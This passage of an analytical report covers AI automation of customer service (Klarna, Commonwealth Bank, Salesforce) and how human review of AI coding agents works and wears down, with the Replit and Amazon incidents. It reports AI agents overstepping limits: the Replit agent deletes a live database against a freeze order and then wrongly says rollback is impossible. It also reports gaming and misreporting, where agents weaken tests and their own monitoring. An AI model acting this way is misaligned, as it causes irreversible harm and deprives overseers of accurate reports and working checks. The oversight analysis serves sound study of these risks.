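But the assistant's two-thirds share of chats probably overstates its share of the work. In May 2025, Klarna still used "a few thousand" outsourced agents, The Star reported. Klarna later said the assistant did the work of 853 agents. If the outsourced agents did the work of 2,000 full-time staff, the assistant would be doing about 30 percent of the total. This estimate is rough because the human agents may also answer phone calls and emails. But it fits the view of Julie Geller, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, who told CX Dive (2025) that the assistant takes the frequent, simple requests.

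When software handles the simple requests, human staff get a harder mix of cases. A staffing plan based on the old average conversation length will then provide too few staff.

The assistant's share of the work also seems to have stopped growing. Klarna reported a share of two-thirds in February 2024 and again in May 2025. On its third-quarter earnings call in November 2025, Klarna (2025) said the assistant did work equivalent to 853 jobs, up from 700, and put the saving at $60 million. That is a 22 percent increase, but Klarna's active customers grew by 28 percent in 2025 alone, so customer growth could explain the increase without any improvement in the software.

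### What the prospectus shows

Klarna filed its prospectus publicly in March 2025, when it was reportedly seeking a valuation of more than $15 billion. Investors had valued it at $45.6 billion in 2021 and $6.7 billion a year later. Klarna had 5,527 full-time employees at the end of 2022 and 3,422 at the end of 2024. In the prospectus, it attributed the fall partly to AI and said it expected further decreases (Banking Dive (2025)).

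The costs in the same document provide a check on the customer service story. Fintech Takes noticed that service and operations costs fell by more in the year before the assistant's launch than in the year after. Klarna was also growing, so the last column of the table divides the costs by the value of the goods its customers bought.

| Year | Service and operations costs | Change | Change per dollar of goods |
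|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2022 | $287 million | | |
| 2023, before the assistant | $240 million | −16% | −25% |
| 2024, with the assistant | $203 million | −15% | −26% |

Costs fell at almost the same rate in both years, so Klarna must have had other ways to save. The assistant may still have helped, because the easiest savings usually come first, which makes a second fall of the same size harder to achieve.

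Klarna's forecast gives a rough idea of how much its AI assistant saved. If service costs had grown in line with sales in 2024, they would have reached about $274 million, some $71 million more than Klarna spent. The $40 million that Klarna expected from the assistant would be a little over half of that gap. The assistant therefore probably saved a lot of money, but investors who credited it with the whole decline since 2022 would have greatly overestimated its effect.

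### A headline figure that leaves out the agents

Klarna's favourite measure of efficiency, revenue per employee, rose from 4 million to 7 million Swedish kronor in a year, according to *Klarna has 1,800 employees it hopes AI will render obsolete* (Hogg, 2024). Chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski wanted to cut the workforce from 3,800 to about 2,000 but set no deadline. Klarna had stopped most hiring outside engineering in 2023 and was letting the workforce shrink as people left. By the end of 2025, revenue per employee had reached $1.24 million, 3.6 times the 2022 level, according to Klarna's *Form 6-K* (2026).

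Klarna's revenue per employee is very weak evidence about its customer service, because most of the agents worked for contractors. When the AI assistant took over the work of 700 outsourced agents, the number of Klarna employees did not have to change. Outsourcing more work would raise revenue per employee even if the same people did the same job. Klarna had about 2,800 employees at the end of 2025. Counting another 2,000 outsourced agents would reduce revenue per worker from $1.24 million to about $730,000.

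Klarna's revenue per employee also rose because its revenue grew. Quarterly revenue rose by 104 percent between late 2022 and late 2025, so the ratio would have doubled even if the number of employees had stayed the same.

The figure became an internal target of sorts. In December 2024, Fortune (2024) reported that Siemiatkowski had promised employees a share of the gains from AI in their pay. On the November 2025 earnings call, he said this gave them the same incentives as investors. Average pay had risen from $126,000 to $232,000 while the number of employees fell by about 47 percent. These figures imply that Klarna's total pay bill fell by only about 2 percent, so shareholders had so far saved little on wages, even though the remaining employees had a direct financial interest in automation.

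### The people who came back

In May 2025, a month after Klarna paused its stock market listing, Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was "lower quality". Klarna was testing an "Uber type of setup", in which agents such as students or people in rural areas log in and work from home. The Star reported that two of these agents had started. Klarna hoped they would eventually replace its outsourced agents, so the total number of people would not necessarily rise.

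Klarna also kept its wider staffing policy. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company was still not replacing employees who left, apart from hiring freelance agents for its outsourcing division. In the Bloomberg interview, Siemiatkowski said he expected the workforce to fall from 3,000 to about 2,500 within a year. He soon clarified his remarks. In *Klarna Isn't Backing Down from AI in Customer Service*, March (2025) treated the new plan as a refinement of the AI strategy.

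Flexible agents could help Klarna handle surges in requests, such as after a payment fault or on a busy shopping day, if enough of them log in. They may be less useful in difficult cases. A student who works a few hours a week will take longer to learn how to handle fraud, and a customer gains little from reaching someone who isn't authorized to cancel a charge.

Klarna also seems to have needed people in customer support. Shortly before its shares began trading in September 2025, it was moving some employees there after cutting their previous jobs, according to three anonymous employees quoted in Briefly's *Klarna is reassigning engineers and marketers to customer support*.

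It is hard to say how much quality had suffered. Later in May, Klarna told investors that customer satisfaction had remained steady since it introduced the assistant, CX Dive reported. Average satisfaction can stay almost the same even when service gets much worse for a small group of customers. If one conversation in 50 is about fraud, and satisfaction with those conversations drops from four points out of five to two, the overall average falls by only 0.04 points. Klarna did not publish satisfaction by type of problem, which would have shown whether the cases most likely to cause harm had got worse.

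### Did the savings last?

Klarna told investors that service costs per transaction had fallen from $0.32 in early 2023 to $0.19 in early 2025. For the second quarter of 2026, Klarna (2026) reported service and operations costs of $58 million and 3.8 million transactions a day, which works out at about $0.17 per transaction. Those costs had risen 14 percent in a year, but the value of goods sold had risen 18 percent.

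Klarna kept its savings after it promised customers they could speak to a person. Either it added few people or those people cost little. We cannot tell from the accounts how long customers now wait to reach one of them, or what that person can do.

Klarna also changed its headline measure. Its press release for the second quarter of 2026 did not mention revenue per employee, and quoted Siemiatkowski as saying, "We measure our progress in transaction margin dollars." This measure is revenue minus the costs of processing payments, bad loans and funding. It excludes customer service costs, so cutting agents does not improve it. Klarna still reports operating profit, which does improve when it spends less on agents, but the new headline measure gives managers no extra reason to cut that spending.

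The highlights of Klarna's November 2026 results also gave no figure for employees or customer service. They listed revenue of about $1 billion (up 12 percent), a 32 percent rise in transaction margin dollars and a net loss of $65 million (Klarna, 2026). Klarna may have left these staffing figures out because it now presents itself as a fast-growing bank, or because headcount could not keep falling at the same rate.

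### Commonwealth Bank and its 45 jobs

Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed its decision more completely, though on a much smaller scale. In July 2025, it said it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an automated voice agent, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union took the case to Australia's workplace tribunal. The union said that calls were increasing, and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones.

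In August, the bank withdrew the cuts and apologised. It admitted that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the jobs were not redundant. The affected workers could keep their roles, move to other jobs in the bank or leave.

Even the bank's own figure did not obviously justify 45 cuts. If a call takes ten minutes, 2,000 calls a week come to about 333 hours of work, which ten employees could do if each spent 35 hours a week on calls. To keep 45 people busy, the average call would have to last about 47 minutes. The jobs may have included other tasks, but in that case a fall in calls was a poor reason to cut them.

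The bank's staff could see the overtime and the queues, and their union could challenge the bank before a tribunal. Klarna's outsourced agents probably had less opportunity to do either, because they worked for other companies. Reversals may therefore be more common where workers have the information and legal standing to contest a cut, even if the cuts are no worse than elsewhere.

### Salesforce's 4,000 support jobs

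Salesforce sells AI agents to other companies, so its own support department also serves to advertise them. In 2025, chief executive Marc Benioff said on a podcast that the company had cut its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 because it needed "less heads".

Salesforce later gave reporters a less dramatic account, saying that Agentforce had reduced the number of support cases, that it no longer had to fill every vacancy for a support engineer, and that it had moved hundreds of employees into sales and other departments. Those transfers explain only part of the reduction of 4,000, and Salesforce did not say how many of the others had resigned or lost their jobs.

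In December 2025, The Information reported that Salesforce executives had lost some confidence in large language models, the technology behind such agents, and that the company was relying more on fixed rules. This was a change to the software, though some readers took it as regret over the job cuts. The change may make the agents more predictable and reduce the need for people. For example, fixed rules can ensure that an agent always asks for proof of identity before a refund, but they don't help with a request that nobody anticipated.

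### How common are reversals?

Surveys suggest that large cuts to customer service are less common than the best-known announcements imply. Gartner surveyed 321 customer service leaders in October 2025 and found that 20 percent had reduced the number of agents because of AI. More than half had kept staffing stable while handling more customers. Growing without hiring also saves money, but it lets a company keep its experienced staff.

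In February 2026, Gartner predicted that half of the companies that had attributed staff cuts to AI would rehire people for similar work by 2027, often under different job titles. Forrester found that 55 percent of employers regret cutting jobs for AI, but its figure covers every kind of work. Neither figure measures how many companies have reversed their cuts. Kate Leggett, a Forrester analyst, told CX Dive (2025) that Klarna had "overpivoted", but according to Klarna's accounts, it kept its savings.

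Bank of America's automated help desk for employees kept its savings without such a public correction. The bank gave employees a version of its assistant, Erica, in 2020, at first for tasks such as resetting passwords. In 2025, the bank said that over 90 percent of employees used the assistant and that calls to the IT service desk had fallen by more than half.

The bank first used the tool for narrow, frequent requests and kept a staffed desk for the rest. However, employee support is easier to automate than a lender's customer service, because an employee with a forgotten password can ask a colleague, and a wrong answer rarely costs that employee money.

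### The four tests

Klarna stopped most hiring in 2023, and its service costs fell that year, before it announced that its AI assistant did the work of 700 agents. The announcement cannot have caused those savings, but it could have influenced later decisions, including the company's target of 2,000 employees and its choice to keep shrinking while it prepared to go public.

The change clearly improved the metric that Klarna showed investors. Siemiatkowski's admission of "lower quality" suggests that something less visible got worse at the same time, which would meet the second test. The admission is unusually good evidence because it comes from the executive responsible, but outsiders can't tell how much harm followed without figures for fraud cases, debt disputes or waiting times.

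Ordinary cost cutting is enough to explain Klarna's use of the assistant, so Klarna fails the third test. An annual saving of $40 million was almost twice its 2024 net profit of $21 million, and that profit depended on a $171 million gain, mainly from selling a business. A company in that position would want to automate simple chats whatever its investors thought. Salesforce fails for the same reason. If each of 4,000 support jobs cost $100,000 a year, removing them all would save $400 million.

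The 45 jobs that Commonwealth Bank decided to cut were too few to impress investors, and the salaries were trivial next to the bank's annual profit of more than A$10 billion. More likely, a manager was trying to meet a department's budget and the bank misjudged how many calls would remain.

Siemiatkowski's statements are the best evidence on the fourth test. He blamed an excessive focus on cost but did not say that investors had demanded the cuts. However, he told investors that employees' pay now rewarded the same efficiency gains that investors wanted. This links the investor narrative to decisions inside Klarna more directly than anything known about Commonwealth Bank.

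Investors' expectations therefore probably affected how Klarna counted its workers more than how many customers could reach a human agent. The freelance agents fit this pattern, since a company can add them without adding employees. Investors' expectations can also encourage a company to keep human backup. In November 2025, Siemiatkowski told investors that banks' 45-minute telephone queues were a thing of the past and that customers' trust would decide who won. A company that sells its shares on that promise has a reason to answer calls promptly, at least while investors can find out how long its customers wait.

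## Who checks the work of AI software engineers?

Engineers usually check the code that AI agents write, and the companies that sell or use these agents mostly say so openly. The engineers' time is scarce, and an agent can take only minutes to write a change that an engineer needs half an hour to read properly. A company that quickly adopts agents therefore has to review fewer of the changes, review them faster or find another way to check them.

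Two well-known failures, at Replit and Amazon, had more to do with permissions than with the number of reviewers. No public document links either failure to what the company told investors.

### From a request to a release

An engineer gives a coding agent a task, such as fixing a page that shows Canadian customers the wrong currency. The agent usually works in a sandbox, a closed-off copy of the code where its mistakes can't reach customers. It finds the relevant files, edits them, runs the program and tries again if something fails. It then submits its edits as a proposed change, which joins the main code once it passes the company's checks. People can step in at six points in this process.

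| Step | What a person can do | What may still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Task approval | Read the agent's plan before it starts | A good plan that the agent carries out badly |
| Permission prompt | Allow or refuse a particular command | A harmful command that looks routine |
| Tests | Decide what the program must do and write checks for it | Anything nobody thought to test |
| Code review | Read the change and ask for corrections | Faults that depend on code outside the change |
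| Staged release | Halt the release if errors rise among the first users | Slow or silent faults, such as a data leak |
| Rollback | Restore the previous version | Deleted records and payments already sent |

Of these checks, permission prompts most easily lose their effect through overuse. An engineer who runs five agents that each ask 20 times an hour gets a prompt every 36 seconds on average. Many engineers will respond by allowing whole classes of command in advance, which is sensible for reading files but risky for deleting them. The risk is greater if an agent uses the engineer's own login, because it can then do everything the engineer can, including things the engineer would never do without asking a colleague.

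Tests take almost no effort to run on every change, but agents often write the tests as well as the code. An agent told to make a failing test pass can fix the program or weaken the test, so there should be some tests it can't edit.

A staged release limits the damage from faults that tests and reviewers miss. If a company with a million customers first sends a new version to 1 percent of them for an hour, a fault that breaks payments reaches 10,000 people instead of everyone. An hour-long trial won't reveal a fault that only appears when the monthly bills go out.

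### From a teammate to an army

Cognition, an American start-up, launched its coding agent Devin in March 2024. *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer*, by its chief executive, Wu (2024), presented Devin as a teammate that could work alongside an engineer or "independently complete tasks for you to review". Devin solved 13.86 percent of the problems in a random quarter of SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real faults and requests in open-source projects, compared with a previous best of 1.96 percent. A customer who gave Devin seven such problems could still expect only about one correct solution, so somebody had to review its work.

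Cognition's account of the engineer's role changed over three later funding rounds, one in September 2025 and two in 2026. Wu (2025) wrote that engineers would become architects who task "an army of autonomous agents". In May 2026, the company announced "a world of self-driving software development" in a post quoted in Built In's *AI Agent Lab Cognition Raises $1B at $26B Valuation*. SiliconANGLE reported the 2026 rounds in *Vibe coding startup Cognition more than doubles valuation in new $1B+ round* (2026) and *AI coding startup Cognition raises $2B at $48B valuation* (2026).

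| Round | Valuation | Annualised revenue | What engineers do |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| September 2025 | $10.2 billion | $73 million (in June) | Act as architects and assign tasks to agents |
| May 2026 | $26 billion | $492 million | Structure problems while an "army of Devins reliably executes" |
| September 2026 | $48 billion | Nearly $900 million | Delegate execution to "swarms of agents" |

None of these descriptions promises that code will go unreviewed, so Cognition's story is quite different from Presto's. But the launch post described reviewing as the engineer's job, and these later descriptions leave it out. Architects don't inspect every brick, though someone else usually inspects the building. Contrary Research's *Cognition*, a profile from a venture capital firm, states the attraction for investors more bluntly, describing Cognition's vision as "a scalable alternative to human engineering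 labor".

Cognition's valuation rose by 85 percent between May and September 2026, and its revenue rose by about 83 percent. Investors therefore paid roughly 53 times annual revenue at both valuations, and sales growth is enough to explain the increase without any new enthusiasm for autonomy. The multiple still depends on a story about future growth, because hardly anyone would pay 53 times revenue for a company they expected to stay the same size.

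After Devin's 2024 launch, a popular video on the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs argued that Cognition's demonstration overstated what Devin had accomplished on a freelance job, SiliconANGLE reports. Cognition's later sales suggest that customers still found the product useful, but sales don't show how much of its output customers had to correct.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave investors a more ambitious account of automated work in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before selling shares to the public. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) reads the company's core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning that AI systems improve AI systems. By his account, the company says it will lose to its rivals otherwise. Human review slows this loop whenever the software has to wait for it. A company with this plan therefore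 has a reason to reduce its need for reviewers, though this comes from competition at least as much as from investors.

### What the share of AI-written code measures

On Alphabet's earnings call in October 2024, chief executive Sundar Pichai said that AI generated more than a quarter of new code at Google, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. In April 2025, he said the share was well over 30 percent, but described it as code for which people had accepted AI suggestions. The Next Web's *Cognition just raised $1 billion at a $26 billion valuation* put the AI-generated share of Cognition's own code at 90 percent in its headline, alongside the valuation.

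These percentages show how widely a company's engineers have adopted AI for writing code, not how much of their work it does. Suppose in one week an agent writes 900 lines for routine web forms, and an engineer writes 100 lines that decide who may withdraw money. AI has written 90 percent of the code, whether or not anyone read the 900 lines. If the agent had needed 1,900 lines to build the same forms, its share would have been 95 percent.

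Deciding what to build, finding the cause of a fault and reviewing a change all take time without adding many lines of code. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites Anthropic research that found AI could in theory handle 94 percent of tasks in software and mathematics but was automating only about 33 percent. Those figures are from early 2026, and the second has probably risen since.

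Pichai at least told investors that a person accepted the code, but not how closely that person had read it. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was more specific in August 2024, writing that developers had shipped 79 percent of the AI-generated changes unaltered in a large upgrade of old Java programs. That could mean that the code was good or that the reviewers were in a hurry. The number of faults found after release would help show which.

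### How much checking do today's agents need?

If agents make fewer mistakes, companies can reasonably review less. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures their ability by time horizon. An agent's time horizon is the length of task it completes successfully half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives about 2 hours and 17 minutes for an agent using GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that abilities relevant to AI research were still improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

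An agent with a 16-hour horizon would still fail half of its attempts at tasks of that length, and companies need far better odds than that before an engineer can leave it alone for two working days. METR based its task times on skilled people who were new to the project, and an engineer who knows the code would often finish sooner. The tasks are also cleaner than most real work, and METR found that agents' scores drop substantially when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check.

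The November results show a similar weakness in judgement. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This matters for code review because a reviewer has to judge whether a change was a good idea as well as whether it runs.

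In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Naam (2026) compared estimates based on METR's benchmark with data that OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside their own companies. At 80 percent success, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Those estimates are partly extrapolations, so the gap isn't entirely due to errors in METR's measurements. The gap is still a good reason for a company to measure its agents' performance on its own code before cutting review.

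The right amount of review also depends on what a fault would cost. Suppose a 30-minute review costs $50 and catches 60 percent of faults. If the average fault does $1,000 of damage, the review pays for itself only when more than 8.3 percent of changes are faulty. If the average fault does $20,000 of damage, that threshold falls to 0.42 percent. If an agent gets 2 percent of its changes wrong, a company could sensibly skip human review for changes to the layout of an internal web page but require it for changes to payment code.

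Models may also differ in how often they cheat, for example by weakening a test so that their code passes. Suppose one model cheats on 1 percent of its changes and a cheaper one on 20 percent. Out of 400 changes a day, four would involve cheating with the first model and 80 with the second. A manager who has relaxed review because one model behaves well has reason to reconsider that decision before switching to another. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its agents had weakened their own monitoring, so checks other than tests are also at risk.

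### Ten reviewers and 400 changes

Ten engineers who each review code for eight hours a day can give 160 changes a 30-minute review. If agents start to produce 400 changes a day, the engineers can either give 40 percent of them that review or spend 12 minutes on each change.

Even this assumes that the engineers do nothing but review. If each spends two hours a day on it, the team can either review 10 percent of the changes fully or give every change three minutes. If all ten reviewed full-time and spent 30 minutes on every change, they would still fall behind by 240 changes a day and have a backlog of 1,200 after a five-day week. Keeping up would take 25 full-time reviewers.

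An unreviewed change just sits in a list, whereas a stopped robotaxi blocks a street while it waits for help. Engineers may therefore start skimming changes to get through the list. The company's figures will still look excellent, since every change has an approval and the number of completed changes has more than doubled. This is an example of the problem Catalini and colleagues model, in which the cost of producing work falls faster than the cost of checking it.

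Short reviews can work better, however. Suppose 20 of the 400 changes are faulty and a 30-minute review catches 60 percent of faults. If the engineers fully review 160 randomly chosen changes, they will catch about five faults on average. If they spend 12 minutes on each of the 400 changes instead, they will catch more as long as the shorter review finds more than 24 percent of faults. It probably does for simple mistakes, but it may catch almost none of the subtle flaws in how two systems interact.

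Spending more time on the riskiest changes helps more than either rule. If 40 of the 400 changes affect payments, personal data or access rights, the engineers could spend an hour on each of those and still have nearly seven minutes for each of the others. Identifying the 40 is difficult because a change that looks harmless can affect a payment system through code the reviewer never sees.

### Agents that review other agents

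Companies can also automate the review. Cognition now sells Devin Security Swarm, which searches a company's code for vulnerabilities, and Devin Auto-Triage, which investigates incidents in live systems. An automated reviewer can read all 400 changes without getting tired, and it will catch many kinds of mistakes better than an engineer with three minutes.

An AI reviewer may share the blind spots of the agent that wrote the code. In the table, 50 of 1,000 changes are faulty. Each AI reviewer catches 80 percent of the faults it can detect, and a human reviewer catches 60 percent of faults of any kind. In the last column, half of the faults come from a misunderstanding that every AI reviewer shares, so none of them detects those 25.

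| Reviewers | Faults left if AI errors are independent | Faults left if half are shared |
|---|---:|---:|
| One AI | 10 | 30 |
| Two AIs | 2 | 26 |
| One AI and one person | 4 | 12 |

If the two AIs' errors are independent, a second AI reviewer is more useful than a person and costs less. If the AIs share half their errors, the second AI removes only four of the remaining faults, while a person removes 18. A company that wrongly assumed independence would expect two faults to remain when there were actually 26.

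Nobody has a general figure for how many errors AI systems share, and it must vary with the kind of work. Having a model from a different developer review the code should help with errors that come from training, but it won't help when both models read the same wrong instructions. Human reviewers share blind spots too, especially if they learned the code from the same colleague or rely on the same AI summary of each change.

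### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with an agent from the company Replit. He had told the agent to make no further changes, but it ran commands that deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies.

The agent then reported that a rollback could not restore the data. The lasting damage was small only because Lemkin tried one anyway and it worked.

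Lemkin told the agent to stop in a chat message, but the agent still had the access it needed to delete the data. A real freeze would have removed that access. More reviewers would have made little difference, because the agent ran its commands directly on the live database instead of proposing a change that someone could read first. Lemkin was also the only human backup, as people who build software this way often are.

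Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company began automatically separating development databases from production ones, so that an agent could experiment without touching live data. It also started work on a mode that would let the agent plan and discuss changes without making them. These safeguards are better than a promise to supervise the agent more closely, because they work even when the user isn't watching.

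### Amazon's outages

Amazon launched its coding agent, Kiro, in July 2025 and encouraged its own engineers to use it. Managers set a goal for 80 percent of developers to use AI for coding every week and tracked adoption closely, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

In December 2025, an interruption hit Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers of Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), what they are spending. The Financial Times reported that it lasted 13 hours and that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make the changes that caused it. Amazon told the newspaper that by default Kiro asks for authorisation before it acts, but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" (*Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*). Cord Cutters News' *Amazon Reportedly Blames Humans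 for AI-Made Code That Broke Amazon’s AWS* explains that Kiro inherited those permissions, so it could make a destructive change without the usual sign-off from several people.

Amazon blamed the interruption on a misconfigured role, which it said could have caused the same problem with any tool or with manual work. It stressed that only one service in one of its 39 regions was affected and that no customer had contacted it about the interruption. It also called the newspaper's report of a second AWS incident "entirely false". Afterwards, it made peer review mandatory for access to production systems.

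Amazon's explanation and the newspaper's account are largely compatible. Granting excessive permissions is a human mistake, and an agent that can act on them quickly makes the mistake more dangerous. Under both accounts, the remedy was to require a second person's approval.

The next failures affected far more people. In early March 2026, Amazon's retail website had four highest-severity incidents in a week. During one, on 5 March, shoppers could not check out or see prices for about six hours. The outage tracker Downdetector received more than 22,000 reports of problems that month, according to *Proceed with caution* (Rogelberg, 2026).

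Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of infrastructure for Amazon's retail site, called engineers to a meeting on 10 March. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) reports that a briefing note listed "novel GenAI usage for which best practices and safeguards are not yet fully established" among the contributing factors. Roytburg writes that an early version of the meeting document also named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025, and that somebody deleted this before the meeting.

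Amazon disputes the connection, saying that only one of the incidents involved AI and none involved AI-written code. In that one case, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. If so, reviewing AI-written code would not have caught the problem, since an engineer made the change. An AI reviewer that consulted the same wiki might have approved it.

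Amazon and the press also disagree about the remedy. According to the Financial Times report *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, Treadwell wrote that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change. Amazon says it introduced no such requirement. Legal Insurrection's *Amazon Implements 90-Day Code Safety Reset after AI-Related Incidents*, which cites Business Insider, describes temporary rules for roughly 335 critical systems. Treadwell called them "controlled friction". Amazon may have tightened checks on critical systems without writing a rule about AI, which would fit both accounts reasonably well.

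Requiring senior sign-off would have taken up much of senior engineers' time. If one senior engineer covers eight colleagues who each make five AI-assisted changes a day, and each check takes 15 minutes, the checks take ten hours a day. PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* points out that this extra work would fall on a much smaller workforce, as Amazon had laid off more than 30,000 people since October 2025. It is not known how many of them reviewed code, but Roytburg describes the 14,000 who left in October as mostly middle managers.

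It is unclear whether AI made Amazon's systems less reliable. Amazon says it has seen no compelling evidence that incidents are more common with AI tools, but The Register's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages* notes that the company has provided no data to check this. An outsider would need the number of incidents per 1,000 changes, with and without AI, for changes of similar difficulty. A list of incidents involving AI would not be enough, because if engineers used AI for 80 percent of their changes, about 80 percent of incidents would involve AI even if it were as safe as working without it.

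### Is there a link to investors?

Amazon's statements about needing fewer people came before the outages. In June 2025, six months before the December interruption, Jassy told employees that efficiency gains from AI would reduce the workforce. This is just enough to pass the first of the four tests. The excessive permissions seem to have been an oversight rather than something Amazon had promised investors.

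On the second test, Amazon's weekly use goal looks like the kind of internal target that can make engineers less careful. They can meet it by using AI more often, whether or not their changes are sound. Treadwell admitted that the site's availability "has not been good recently", so a less visible measure did get worse while managers were pushing adoption. But there is no evidence that Amazon showed investors the 80 percent figure, and Amazon also sells Kiro to other companies, which gave it another reason to want heavy use by its own staff.

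The third test is whether the direct saving was too small to explain the change. For code review, the saving is plainly large enough. In the example with 400 changes a day, the team needs 15 more reviewers to keep up. At $100 an hour, they would cost about $3 million a year, more than the original ten cost. Even a company with no outside shareholders would be tempted to save that money.

The fourth test requires documents or witnesses. Jassy told investors on an earnings call that the October layoffs were about culture, while an internal memo about them cited the need to adapt to "transformative technology". Neither statement is about who reviews code or what an agent may do without permission, so the idea that investors' expectations weakened Amazon's checks is an inference from timing and incentives.

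The evidence is even weaker for Replit. Its agent could reach a live database because the product did not yet separate development from production, and a young company rushing to win customers might make that choice whatever its investors believed. The deletion doesn't seem to have deterred investors for long, since Replit raised $250 million at a valuation of $3 billion two months later, in September 2025.

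Investor narratives about Cognition could affect human review only through its customers, who decide how much of Devin's work to check. A bank that has read about swarms of agents may assign too few reviewers, in response to a sales pitch much like the one investors hear. Nvidia hears both pitches because it is an investor in Cognition and a customer of Devin. No public evidence shows that any customer has cut its reviewers for this reason.

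Amazon did the opposite of what the investor explanation would predict. It planned to spend $200 billion in 2026, largely on AI, and had a strong incentive to tell shareholders that the technology was saving labour. It still made peer review mandatory for production access, and admitted that its systems had let one team's error have a "broader impact than it should have" (Fortune, 2026).

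## Would more human backup make these systems safer?

Adding people to an automated system may not make it safer, and occasionally makes it less safe. People are bad at watching a machine that almost never fails, and they lose skills they rarely use. A company that cuts its human backup can therefore argue that it has lost very little. This argument is strong if the people only watched or clicked "approve", but much weaker if they answered queries the system sent them or stood ready for an emergency.

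### The ironies of automation

The classic version of this argument comes from factories and aircraft cockpits. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that designers who think operators are unreliable automate everything they can and leave operators the tasks that were too hard to automate. Those tasks are mostly watching for faults and taking over when one occurs.

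Taking over from an automated system requires practice. An experienced operator can bring an industrial process to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. An expert who has only watched for a long time may perform like a novice when they have to take over, and by then something has already gone wrong.

Taking over from an automated system also requires knowing what the process is currently doing. Operators who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone responding to an alarm has to act before they understand what is happening.

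Companies often install a computer because it makes certain decisions better than a person, and then ask a person to check those decisions. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", because the person can judge only whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge also worried that automated plants depended on the skills of people who used to run them by hand, which later operators would lack. Code review may have the same problem today, since most senior engineers learned by writing code themselves.

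The paper bases its argument on other people's studies, and it mostly concerns operators who seldom had to intervene. A remote assistant who answers questions from dozens of cars gets much more practice.

### Watching and taking over

Bainbridge relied on experiments that the psychologist Norman Mackworth published in 1950. They suggested that even a highly motivated person can't pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment*, a study involving air traffic controllers, cites a later result in which people detected 15 percent fewer targets within 30 minutes of a monotonous task. Someone who began by spotting 80 of every 100 faults would then spot 68.

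*The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue* lists rare critical events among the conditions that researchers have linked to this decline. So a person watching a machine may pay less attention if it fails less often. *Underload on the Road* (McWilliams and Ward, 2021) describes this problem in partially automated cars, whose drivers have so little to do on a highway that they respond less well to a threat the car has missed.

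Other experiments measure how long drivers need to take back control. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review, found that the mean takeover time ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds between studies and averaged 2.72 seconds. At 30 miles per hour, a car travels 36 metres in 2.72 seconds and 265 metres in 19.79 seconds.

Drivers can be slower still when nothing is urgent. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) cites a study in which drivers took 1.9 to 25.7 seconds to take control in such cases. It also warns that a fast takeover isn't necessarily safe, since a driver may grab the wheel before understanding the scene. Much of this research uses simulators, and times in real cars can differ substantially.

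These results are strong evidence against relying on a person who watches for hours and then has seconds to act. A second watcher may add little, because the same quiet road bores both of them and they are likely to lose attention at the same time.

### Do AI agents wear down the people who oversee them?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) extend Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. They argue that overseeing an agent degrades the abilities that oversight requires. The agent keeps asking for permission, and the user, who wants the job finished, gradually stops reading the requests. Experienced developers start to assume that an agent will do what its plan says and that code is correct if it passes its tests. They also get less practice at the work they are supposed to judge.

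The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. Companies often use signals such as users' approvals to evaluate and retrain their agents. If tired users approve anything that reads fluently, training may favour agents that write confident, easily skimmed summaries, and those summaries make the next fault harder to spot. The loop is plausible, and there is evidence that users prefer models that flatter them, but Mitchell and colleagues don't show that it has occurred with agents.

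The evidence that people lose skills is also thinner than the evidence on vigilance. Much of it comes from users' own accounts or from other kinds of work. One study found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but it did not test whether engineers catch fewer faults after a year of reviewing agents' code.

Mitchell and colleagues propose changes of six kinds. The table gives an example of each, with a difficulty it would face.

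| Kind of change | Example | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Friction | Reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's | Slows work, and users may dislike it |
| Decision design | The agent submits a complete piece of work instead of many small requests | A harmful step may come before the review |
| Monitoring | Software checks whether reviews get shorter while approval rates stay the same | Managers may use the data to judge staff |
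| Training | Reviewers regularly do the work without AI | Takes time away from reviewing |
| Scheduling | Reviewers take breaks and rotate between tasks | Needs more people |
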